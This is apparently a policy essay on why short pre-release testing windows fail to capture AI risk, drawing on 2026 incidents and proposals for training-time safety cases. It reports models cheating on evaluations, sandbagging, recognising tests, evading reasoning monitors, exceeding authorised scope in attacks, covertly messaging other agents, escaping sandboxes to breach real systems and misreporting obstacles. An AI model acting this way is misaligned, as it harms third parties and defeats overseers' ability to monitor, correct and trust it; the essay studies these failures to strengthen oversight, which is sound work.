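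Even so, the result applies only to networks like the one AISI built. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ways the network differed from a real company's: it was small, some standard Windows protections were off, and no security staff were watching. The models' safeguards were also off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that an error in the set-up put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without passwords. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

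Some sceptics doubt that results like these are much use for judging danger. Epoch AI, a research group, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a reasonable warning against treating a test score as a forecast of harm, but a much weaker argument that the model lacks the capability, because an attacker also needs a motive, a way past the safeguards and a way into the target.

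A model can also appear to succeed by cheating. AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, which it defines as using a shortcut outside the task or against its rules. All five models in the study tried it, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that copies an answer from the testing software has not shown that it can break into the target, so AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing a result. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that pressure to move fast may leave outside testers too little time for such checks. It adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

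Tests can also be too easy. If a model passes every task, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has the same problem with its suite of shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

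A perfect score is enough to show that a model is "covered" under the order, because it is over any threshold the tests can measure. It is much less useful for deciding what precautions to take, because a model that can do two days of expert work would get the same score as one that can do two months of it, though the second could attack far better-defended targets.

### How much a clean record rules out

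Suppose that a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its uses, and that testers run *n* independent trials that resemble those uses. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be without making a clean record very surprising, statisticians usually set this probability at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

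Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this upper bound the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a test of that size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million similar uses |
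|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model passes 3,000 independent tests that are representative of real use, without a single failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A public version used a million times a day could therefore still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. The true rate might also be zero, since the bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results, not an estimate of how often the model fails.

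How much that matters depends on the kind of failure. A thousand misfiled documents a day among a million users is a nuisance that companies already tolerate. If the failure is an attack on a hospital's network, even the figure in the last row of the table is alarming.

Serious misbehaviour can be rare enough that a small test could easily miss it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran an unusually large test, simulating the model's use on 54,218 coding tasks of the kind its own staff give to models, and had the transcripts checked for misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Astra extracted a credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

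Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. At that rate, a tester who ran only 3,000 of the tasks would have had a 15% chance of seeing no serious flag, and one who ran 300 would have had an 83% chance. A few hundred trials would therefore not have shown even the rough size of the problem. A million such tasks a day would produce about 630 flags daily. These were flags, not confirmed harms, and OpenAI cautions that its staff's coding tasks are not a direct guide to what the public will do with a model.

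The bound from the rule of three depends on the number of trials, however skilled the testers are. A longer window improves it only if testers use the extra time to run more trials. They can also get more trials by running many copies of a model at once.

### What parallel copies cannot show

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. One copy running continuously could fit about 46 such attempts into 30 days, and 46 clean results would rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%. Given enough computers, running 3,000 attempts side by side would take a day or two and cost about $500,000, a small sum for a government. Checking the results would be harder, because 3,000 attempts add up to more than 46,000 hours of activity. Software can pick out suspicious passages for people to read, as AISI's does, but AISI says its monitor may miss some.

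The trials also have to cover different situations. If testers run the same simulated office 3,000 times, they learn a lot about how the model behaves in that office but little about how it behaves in a bank, in another language or with a user who keeps changing the instructions.

Testers cannot make up for a short test by running more copies of an agent. Suppose a company lets an agent keep its accounts, and the agent makes a small error in the first week. The error comes to light at the end of the quarter, when the agent must either report it or hide it. Testers who run 1,000 copies for 30 days will not see which it does, because no copy reaches day 90. The same limit applies to an agent that gradually collects passwords and permissions over months of useful work, or to users who check its output carefully at first and later stop.

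Testers can partly get round this by starting trials partway through a scenario. In one of OpenAI's tests, each trial begins just after a second model has denied the tested model permission to do something, so testers don't have to wait for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of trials, and Astra in none. Similarly, a tester could give an agent three months of invented accounts and begin on day 90. But someone has to think of the situation beforehand, and the invented history has to be convincing.

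Testers who run copies separately also learn little about what happens when agents meet. OpenAI found that 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts from the test with the forbidden route included some speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI is still developing tests of this behaviour and says that none of its current measurements capture one form of it that its staff have noticed internally.

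### When a model recognises the test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption can be false if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *q* of its *n* tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *q*) tests are informative, so the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, the testers have effectively run 300, and a clean record bounds the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, they learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, however many more tests of the same kind they run.

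Nobody knows *q* for any current model. Researchers usually look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. He expects future versions to be evaluation-aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course. A rise between two models is not enough evidence for that forecast, but the rise is bad for anyone who relies on behavioural tests.

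Test environments can also reveal that a model is being tested. AISI reported in April that an open-source agent in one of its isolated test systems worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures. A government laboratory that tests every major model may be easier to recognise than an ordinary customer.

A model may also do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. This shows that Astra can sandbag when asked, and OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from such instructed tests. Still, the result is another reason to be suspicious of a low score.

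A model that recognises a test can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where it had permission to attack only certain systems. In 29.2% of runs, the model went outside that scope and completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI called simulation awareness the main limit on the result. The 29.2% figure is too high as a guide to real use if Astra attacked because it had noticed that the targets were fake, and too low if it recognised some runs as tests and restrained itself in those.

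Other features of the test make the number hard to interpret. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. OpenAI's filters for blocking such attacks were off. But after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets outside those limits, so the vague instructions cannot fully explain its behaviour.

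This result differs sharply from OpenAI's own. Astra behaved far better than Sol in OpenAI's test with the forbidden route (0% against 55.4%), but far worse in AISI's simulation. Both tests examined whether the models stayed within the limits of a hacking task, and both could be accurate, because a model's tendencies depend heavily on the situation. A government that had run only one test would have been wrong about which model was safer in the other. On 9 September, before AISI published, OpenAI added a note to its system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

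### The case for testing

Testing is still useful, and its defenders can point to a good record. Zero Energy is probably their best example. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Those four days settled a question that AISI had not expected to settle until at least 2027. Thirty days is plenty for a test that already exists, but this one had taken five months to build, so a government that wants useful answers from a short window needs to pay for testers all year round.

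Tests have also changed what companies do. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its cybersecurity scale. The company then encrypted stored versions of the model, tightened their isolation and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Without the finding, it would have had little reason to accept the burden of these measures.

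The strongest case is OpenAI's decision in late September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. OpenAI said that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The tests caught a fault in the model's tendencies before release, even though tendencies are the hardest thing to test for. OpenAI gave up a flagship release in the middle of a race with Anthropic, which suggests that developers will not always find an excuse to ship.

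But OpenAI ran these tests itself. Its staff knew how the model was trained, could see all its reasoning and had no 30-day limit. They could also stop the release, which officials cannot do under the June order. The case shows that tests can catch a bad tendency when the testers have full access and their employer is willing to act. It is unclear whether outsiders would have found the same fault in a month.

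It is also unclear whether the replacement fixed everything. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had also found problems with honest reporting in the version it scrapped.

Government testers have found faults that a developer missed, though not always before release. In July 2025 CAISI, the federal testing center, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and studied how it worked. The team attacked the product again after release and found two new security flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and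 UK AISI* (2025). If the testers' access had ended at release, OpenAI might not have learned of the flaws until an attacker used them.

### Which remedies extend the window

People who accept these limits usually propose giving testers earlier, better or repeated access. They often present these proposals together, but only some fit inside a testing window.

With better access, testers can learn more in the same 30 days. They can run a version of the model without safeguards, give it a larger budget and better tools, and read its full reasoning. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in its study of cheating, so it had to leave both out of part of the analysis. Reading the reasoning is of limited help, because models often cheated without writing anything about it. Access to the weights would let specialists look for signs of sandbagging or evaluation awareness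 in the model's internal calculations as well as in its words. These methods are still immature, and developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Even with better access, officials' involvement would still end once they had examined a model and reported on it.

If a developer hands over a version of its model two months before release so that testers have time to build suitable tasks, that only lengthens the testing window. But the model keeps changing. One version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times, and a later version completed it six times. With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference, but the later version also completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete. Early results therefore become outdated, and somebody has to test the final version again. If the government responds by asking for every important version during training, it has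 started to supervise the training.

Repeated tests after release are a form of continuing supervision. They address later modifications, better tools and failures that take more than a month to appear. A law would have to give testers access for as long as the model is in use and specify which changes require another test. It would also have to specify what happens after a bad result, since a developer cannot hold back a model that it has already released. Placing outside evaluators permanently inside a company would have much the same effect as repeated testing.

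Good tests also depend on information about earlier incidents. AISI found such information valuable in assessing Astra, and OpenAI designed its test with the forbidden route after the Hugging Face breach. Someone therefore has to keep track of incidents between releases. According to AISI, how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question. More realistic tests might help, but they are also risky. In AISI's cyber tests this year, agents acted beyond their permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs.

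Monitoring a released model gives far more data than any test. At a million uses a day, the public produces 3,000 trials in less than five minutes, and there is no simulation for the model to recognise. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, and says this takes significant computing power. But the monitor still has to recognise failures, which is getting harder because Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. Every failure it finds has also already affected a real user or target. A developer can often learn from the first few coding mistakes or unwanted purchases and repair the damage, but even the first attack that disables a hospital may do serious harm before anyone can respond.

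## Risks that arise before a model is released

A thirty-day review before release comes after most of a model's training and often after weeks of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that safety policy should therefore not centre on release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Crash-testing before sale makes sense for cars because a car in the factory endangers hardly anyone. METR compares a powerful model to a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory has to keep secure from the day it starts work.

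The argument has three premises:

1. Models act on real computer systems during training, testing and internal use.
2. Some of the harm they can do there does not depend on release.
3. A review just before release comes too late to prevent that harm.

If all three are true, a law that applies only once a model is released will miss some of the danger. METR still thinks reviews before release are probably necessary, because they can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or weapons, but not sufficient.

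METR worried that a spy or criminal could steal a model's weights, an employee could misuse the model in secret, or an AI agent could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Theft is the simplest case. If someone copies the weights in March, a review in June can't undo the theft. A company can end public misuse by switching off its service, but the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist, even if the company has stopped work on the model.

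In January 2025 this was mostly reasoning about what could happen. Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to check parts of it.

### What happened in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible for the incidents. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

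| Date in 2026 | Stage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic: hacking tests with an outside partner | Models breached three organisations, reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems |
| May | OpenAI: training and other research runs | Agents used other people's publicly exposed login details on Hugging Face and created a repository there |
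| 8–19 July | OpenAI: hacking tests | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and took over a research cluster at OpenAI |
| 25–28 July | AISI: hacking tests with internet access | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training run | An agent got round internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot |

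The behaviour behind the July attack first appeared in training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, although OpenAI meant its agents to work separately. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over one training run, as did elaborate cheating, which the training then rewarded.

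OpenAI had several chances to act on this. A team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this incident among several warning signs. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, 60 days after the first note. OpenAI detected the intrusion only after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and it later paused some training.

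Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report is the closest thing to an outside check on the company's account, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their text. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

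A 30-day review could not have prevented the breach. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so no testing window would have opened for it. Even if OpenAI had planned to give the prototype to partners on 1 September, government access would have begun on 2 August at the earliest, three weeks after the breach. Access in June would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI would have continued its own tests while officials examined the model. A review of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the breach, could have shown officials how well it hacked, but Executive Order 14409 gives them no authority over how a company isolates its experiments.

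Monitoring the tests would have been more useful. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it used in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

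The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs but kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed that publishing its malicious code would be wrong if the internet was real, then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. The third model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic did not intend this internal research model for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents.

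A government review would not have prevented these break-ins either. They happened during safety tests, and the immediate cause was the network connection, which a review of a model's hacking ability would not normally examine. Officials might have found the problem by inspecting Anthropic's test equipment and records, but that would have been an inspection of the company rather than a review of the model.

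AISI's incident is more awkward for supporters of testing windows, because AISI is a government tester. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its first alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days.

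AISI was comparing two simulated networks, not reviewing a model for release. But a review would use much the same methods, giving the model internet access and switching off the developer's safety filters, so a testing window could cause an incident of this kind. AISI could fairly reply that its job is to find such behaviour and that it is better to find it in a laboratory, which is a good reason to run the tests if the laboratory is secure enough.

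The September case involved a model still in training, so a review before release would again have come too late. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the affected run. The company had published its plan for tighter controls less than a month earlier. The agents that used other people's login details in May were also in training or research runs, well before any review.

None of these incidents involved stolen weights or an employee misusing a model, so concern about those two dangers still rests on METR's reasoning. The incidents are good evidence for the third danger, that agents will act outside their instructions. They show that unreleased models can reach real systems and do some harm there, but not that the harm would be large.

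### The incidents that companies do not report

There are probably other cases. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then described more than ten other websites the agents had used to communicate. Reuters noted that this did not amount to hacking.

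OpenAI said the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour during training or testing, especially when it falls short of a security breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The company did send European Union regulators an incident report about the wiki, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

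METR has collected 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The list does not measure how often agents misbehave, since nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or how many runs produced the 44.

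A review before release lets officials examine a model, but it does not necessarily show them how earlier versions behaved. If a company does not disclose its past failures, government testers may spend their 30 days looking for the wrong problems.

### Models that help build their successors

A model can also affect the public even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Developers use models to write training code, run experiments, grade newer models' answers and check those models for faults. The results of this work end up in later products.

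A fault can pass from one model to the next. Suppose a company uses model A to grade the answers of model B during training, and A tends to give high marks to reports that leave out failed tests. B will learn to leave them out. If the company then uses A to check B for dishonesty, A may miss the fault it helped to create. Government testers would see B months later and might never learn about A. METR also considered the possibility that a model used internally could deliberately sabotage research.

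The other danger is that a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Suppose a company keeps its best model to itself for three months, and using it doubles the pace of research. The company could then make as much progress as it would previously have made in six months, all before outsiders saw the model. A review designed for small improvements between models would have to assess a much larger one. METR also worries that such a lead could give a company great power without the public knowing.

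Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in this work over the same period. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 26% is a share of working time, that the tasks follow one after another, and that Claude does its share instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the work speeds up by a factor of

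1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

AI can lead a large share of the work without greatly speeding up the whole. To double the speed through AI-led work alone, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude produces.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking. That pace cannot last, because the share cannot exceed 100% and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. But if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, an unreleased model's influence on its successor is now a practical concern. A 30-day review could catch an inherited fault that showed up in tests, but it could not slow the research or reveal how the model acquired it.

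### Small losses and poor security

People who think these worries are exaggerated can point out that the incidents did little lasting damage. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). None of the known incidents comes close to the American bills' definition of a catastrophe.

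The damage was limited partly because the agents were after a better test score. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control across several clusters of servers. Someone who wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage with that access. AISI similarly says that the outcome in its own case often depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. However, Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, so these incidents should not be treated as failed attempts at something worse.

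A better objection is that several of the incidents resulted from badly run tests. Anthropic describes its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' aims. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Both organisations can correct these mistakes fairly easily.

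OpenAI's case is harder to explain away because the company had tested its isolated environment, but the agents found flaws in supporting software that nobody had known about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September incident, in which one agent contacted a chatbot, gives this view some support, though it was much less serious than the Hugging Face incident.

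OpenAI has since tightened its own rules and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the July attack if staff had followed it, but in June they had a real warning and let the test continue.

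Even if better security would solve the whole problem, release would still not be a good trigger for regulation, because a review before release does not require companies to secure earlier tests or monitor training runs. Opponents of regulation can argue that companies will do these things anyway, because incidents are expensive and embarrassing. Supporters of binding rules can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic already had those incentives when the incidents happened.

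### Internal use as a trigger

A legislature could move the testing window earlier, so that developers would have to give officials access to a new model before staff could use it widely inside the company. METR recommended in 2025 that developers at least run their own tests for dangerous capabilities at that point. An earlier window would also cover models that a company never plans to sell. The FRONTIER Act already treats internal use as something that large developers must manage.

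It is hard to decide how much internal use should bring a model under the rules. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule limited to widely used models would not have applied to it. A rule covering any internal use would apply to a great many experimental versions, and a 30-day wait for each would nearly halt research. Hacking tests are also a form of internal use, and officials cannot sensibly require test results before they allow the tests. Some of the behaviour began even earlier, during training.

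For models that help with research, it makes more sense for internal use to trigger the review. A company can reasonably wait a few weeks for a review before letting a new model work across its code and experiments. Reviewers would need to examine what the model can do, which systems it can reach, who is watching it and how quickly staff can stop it. The June order covers only its hacking ability.

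METR has already run an exercise that shows how such a review might work. According to Wiblin, in a podcast recorded in May 2026, it placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks. The tester had to imagine being an "evil Claude" and work out how to launch a rogue AI inside the company without being caught. The exercise fitted within 30 days, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to let an outsider in.

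Congress has not decided when government oversight should begin. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on a bill. The leading proposals include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Either could cover an unreleased model, but only if the law's definitions include training, testing and internal use.

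## What developers would have to show before and during training

If Congress extends oversight to training, it will have to decide what a developer must show before a training run starts or continues. The conditions under discussion differ mainly in how much the developer must prove and who can prevent or stop the run. The table gives a simplified version of each, from least to most strict.

| Condition | What the developer submits | Who decides | What follows a refusal |
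|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | Size, dates and purpose of the run | Nobody; an agency records the notice | Officials cannot refuse, but can fine a company that gives no notice |
| Security of the weights | Evidence of access controls, isolation and attack tests | An agency or outside inspector | The developer fixes the weakness before it starts |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe | The company's own officers, an outside verifier or an agency | The run waits for a better case |
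| Checks at fixed points | New test results at each point | A stop rule set in advance | The run stops, and the developer changes the safeguards or goes back to an earlier version |
| Licence | A full application | An agency | Training is illegal, though the developer can appeal |
| Moratorium | Nothing | The legislature | Nobody may train until the moratorium ends |

Giving notice of a training run is a small burden for a developer, and it gives officials time to prepare. AISI needed five months to build its hardest hacking test, so an agency that learns in March about a run due to finish in September could have a suitable test ready. But a notice requirement alone doesn't restrict how the company trains its model.

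A security condition has to prevent theft of the weights and also keep the model from escaping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company currently addresses the second problem by training frontier models without live internet access, on computer clusters cut off from outside networks, and by having its strongest models try to break out. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but finds training security the least controversial of the proposals. An inspector can check most of it without predicting what a model will do.

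A safety case is harder to write and to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to development as well as deployment. The main difference from a testing window is that the developer must give good reasons to think a training run safe before it can go ahead. In a testing window, officials look for a danger, and the release goes ahead if they find none.

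A model changes as it trains, so a case written in March may no longer be true in May. Regulators can require checks at fixed points and a stop rule, which specifies a result that both sides agree in advance will halt the run. Agreeing in advance matters because staff halfway through an expensive run have a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found similar provisions in the companies' own policies, which set conditions for halting development and called for tests during training.

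A regulator could schedule safety checks by date, by computation used or by what the model can do, and the best choice is not obvious. OpenAI prefers capability, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company wants developers to show at each agreed level that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. It proposes perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, as one measure of capability. OpenAI has not said where the first level should be or how a developer would pass.

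### One safety case in outline

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper offers early guidelines rather than a finished method, and OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

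Suppose a developer is halfway through such a run and wants to continue for two more weeks. The developer claims that the extra training will not lead the model to cause serious harm outside the company's research systems. The run and its numbers are invented, but the kinds of evidence come from OpenAI's guidelines.

Developers would have to show that training is not teaching the model to misbehave. They would need evidence that staff and AI agents have reviewed the training tasks and removed those that reward cheating, and that the graders, programs that score the model's attempts, penalise it for attacking the test environment. They would also need to show that they track how often the model recognises a test and have set a rate above which training cannot continue. Finally, they would need to show that the graders have no access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model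 might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning to get better marks, and the monitors would lose their best source of information.

The developer has to show that a model that tries to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, will fail. To test this, the developer uses recent versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach from there.

Developers have to show that their monitoring will alert staff in time if containment fails. Software tracks the agents' actions as they happen, alerts a person on call and can pause the run by itself. It stores the records in a form that nobody can alter, so an agent can't hide what it did.

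Now put numbers on it. Suppose that the model will try to escape 1,000 times in the two weeks, out of ten million attempts at training tasks. If the sandbox stops a fraction *s* of these escapes and the monitor catches a fraction *m* of the rest in time, the expected number of escapes that nobody catches is

*E* = 1,000 × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*),

and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*E*).

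| Sandbox stops | Monitor catches in time | Expected uncaught escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |

The developer's case used the figures in the first row, which are already poor. A reviewer then notices that the 95% catch rate comes from tests on an earlier version of the model, which usually wrote down its plans. The latest version often doesn't, and the monitor catches only half of its escapes. This gap should stop the run, because an uncaught escape is now almost certain.

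The developer can close the gap by improving either the monitor or the sandbox. If it claims that a rebuilt sandbox stops 99.99% of escapes, the reviewer should ask for the evidence. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30,000 independent escape attempts with no successes, and those attempts would have to be as sophisticated as the ones the model will make in two weeks. The formula behind the table also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A model that can escape the sandbox may also be unusually good at avoiding the monitor, in which case the true risk is higher than the table shows.

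The example also shows why failed escapes matter. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi liked most of OpenAI's list but wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He is right, because a developer that records only successful escapes would report few or no incidents in a fortnight with a thousand attempts, and would miss the best evidence that its claim about training was false.

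### Whether anyone can judge such a case

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run. Staff are also supposed to record dissent by imagining in advance how the run might go wrong. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that the decision does not rest with one layer of management. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. All of these people, including those thezvi would add, belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

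Outsiders have begun to get in. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to work secretly against their developer;
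- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are close to the claims in a safety case. Apollo will see training data, intermediate versions of models and records of flagged behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

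This is a serious test of whether outsiders can judge such claims, but the assessors do not approve training runs and have no power to stop anything. A four-month study would also finish long after the two-week extension in the example, and thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

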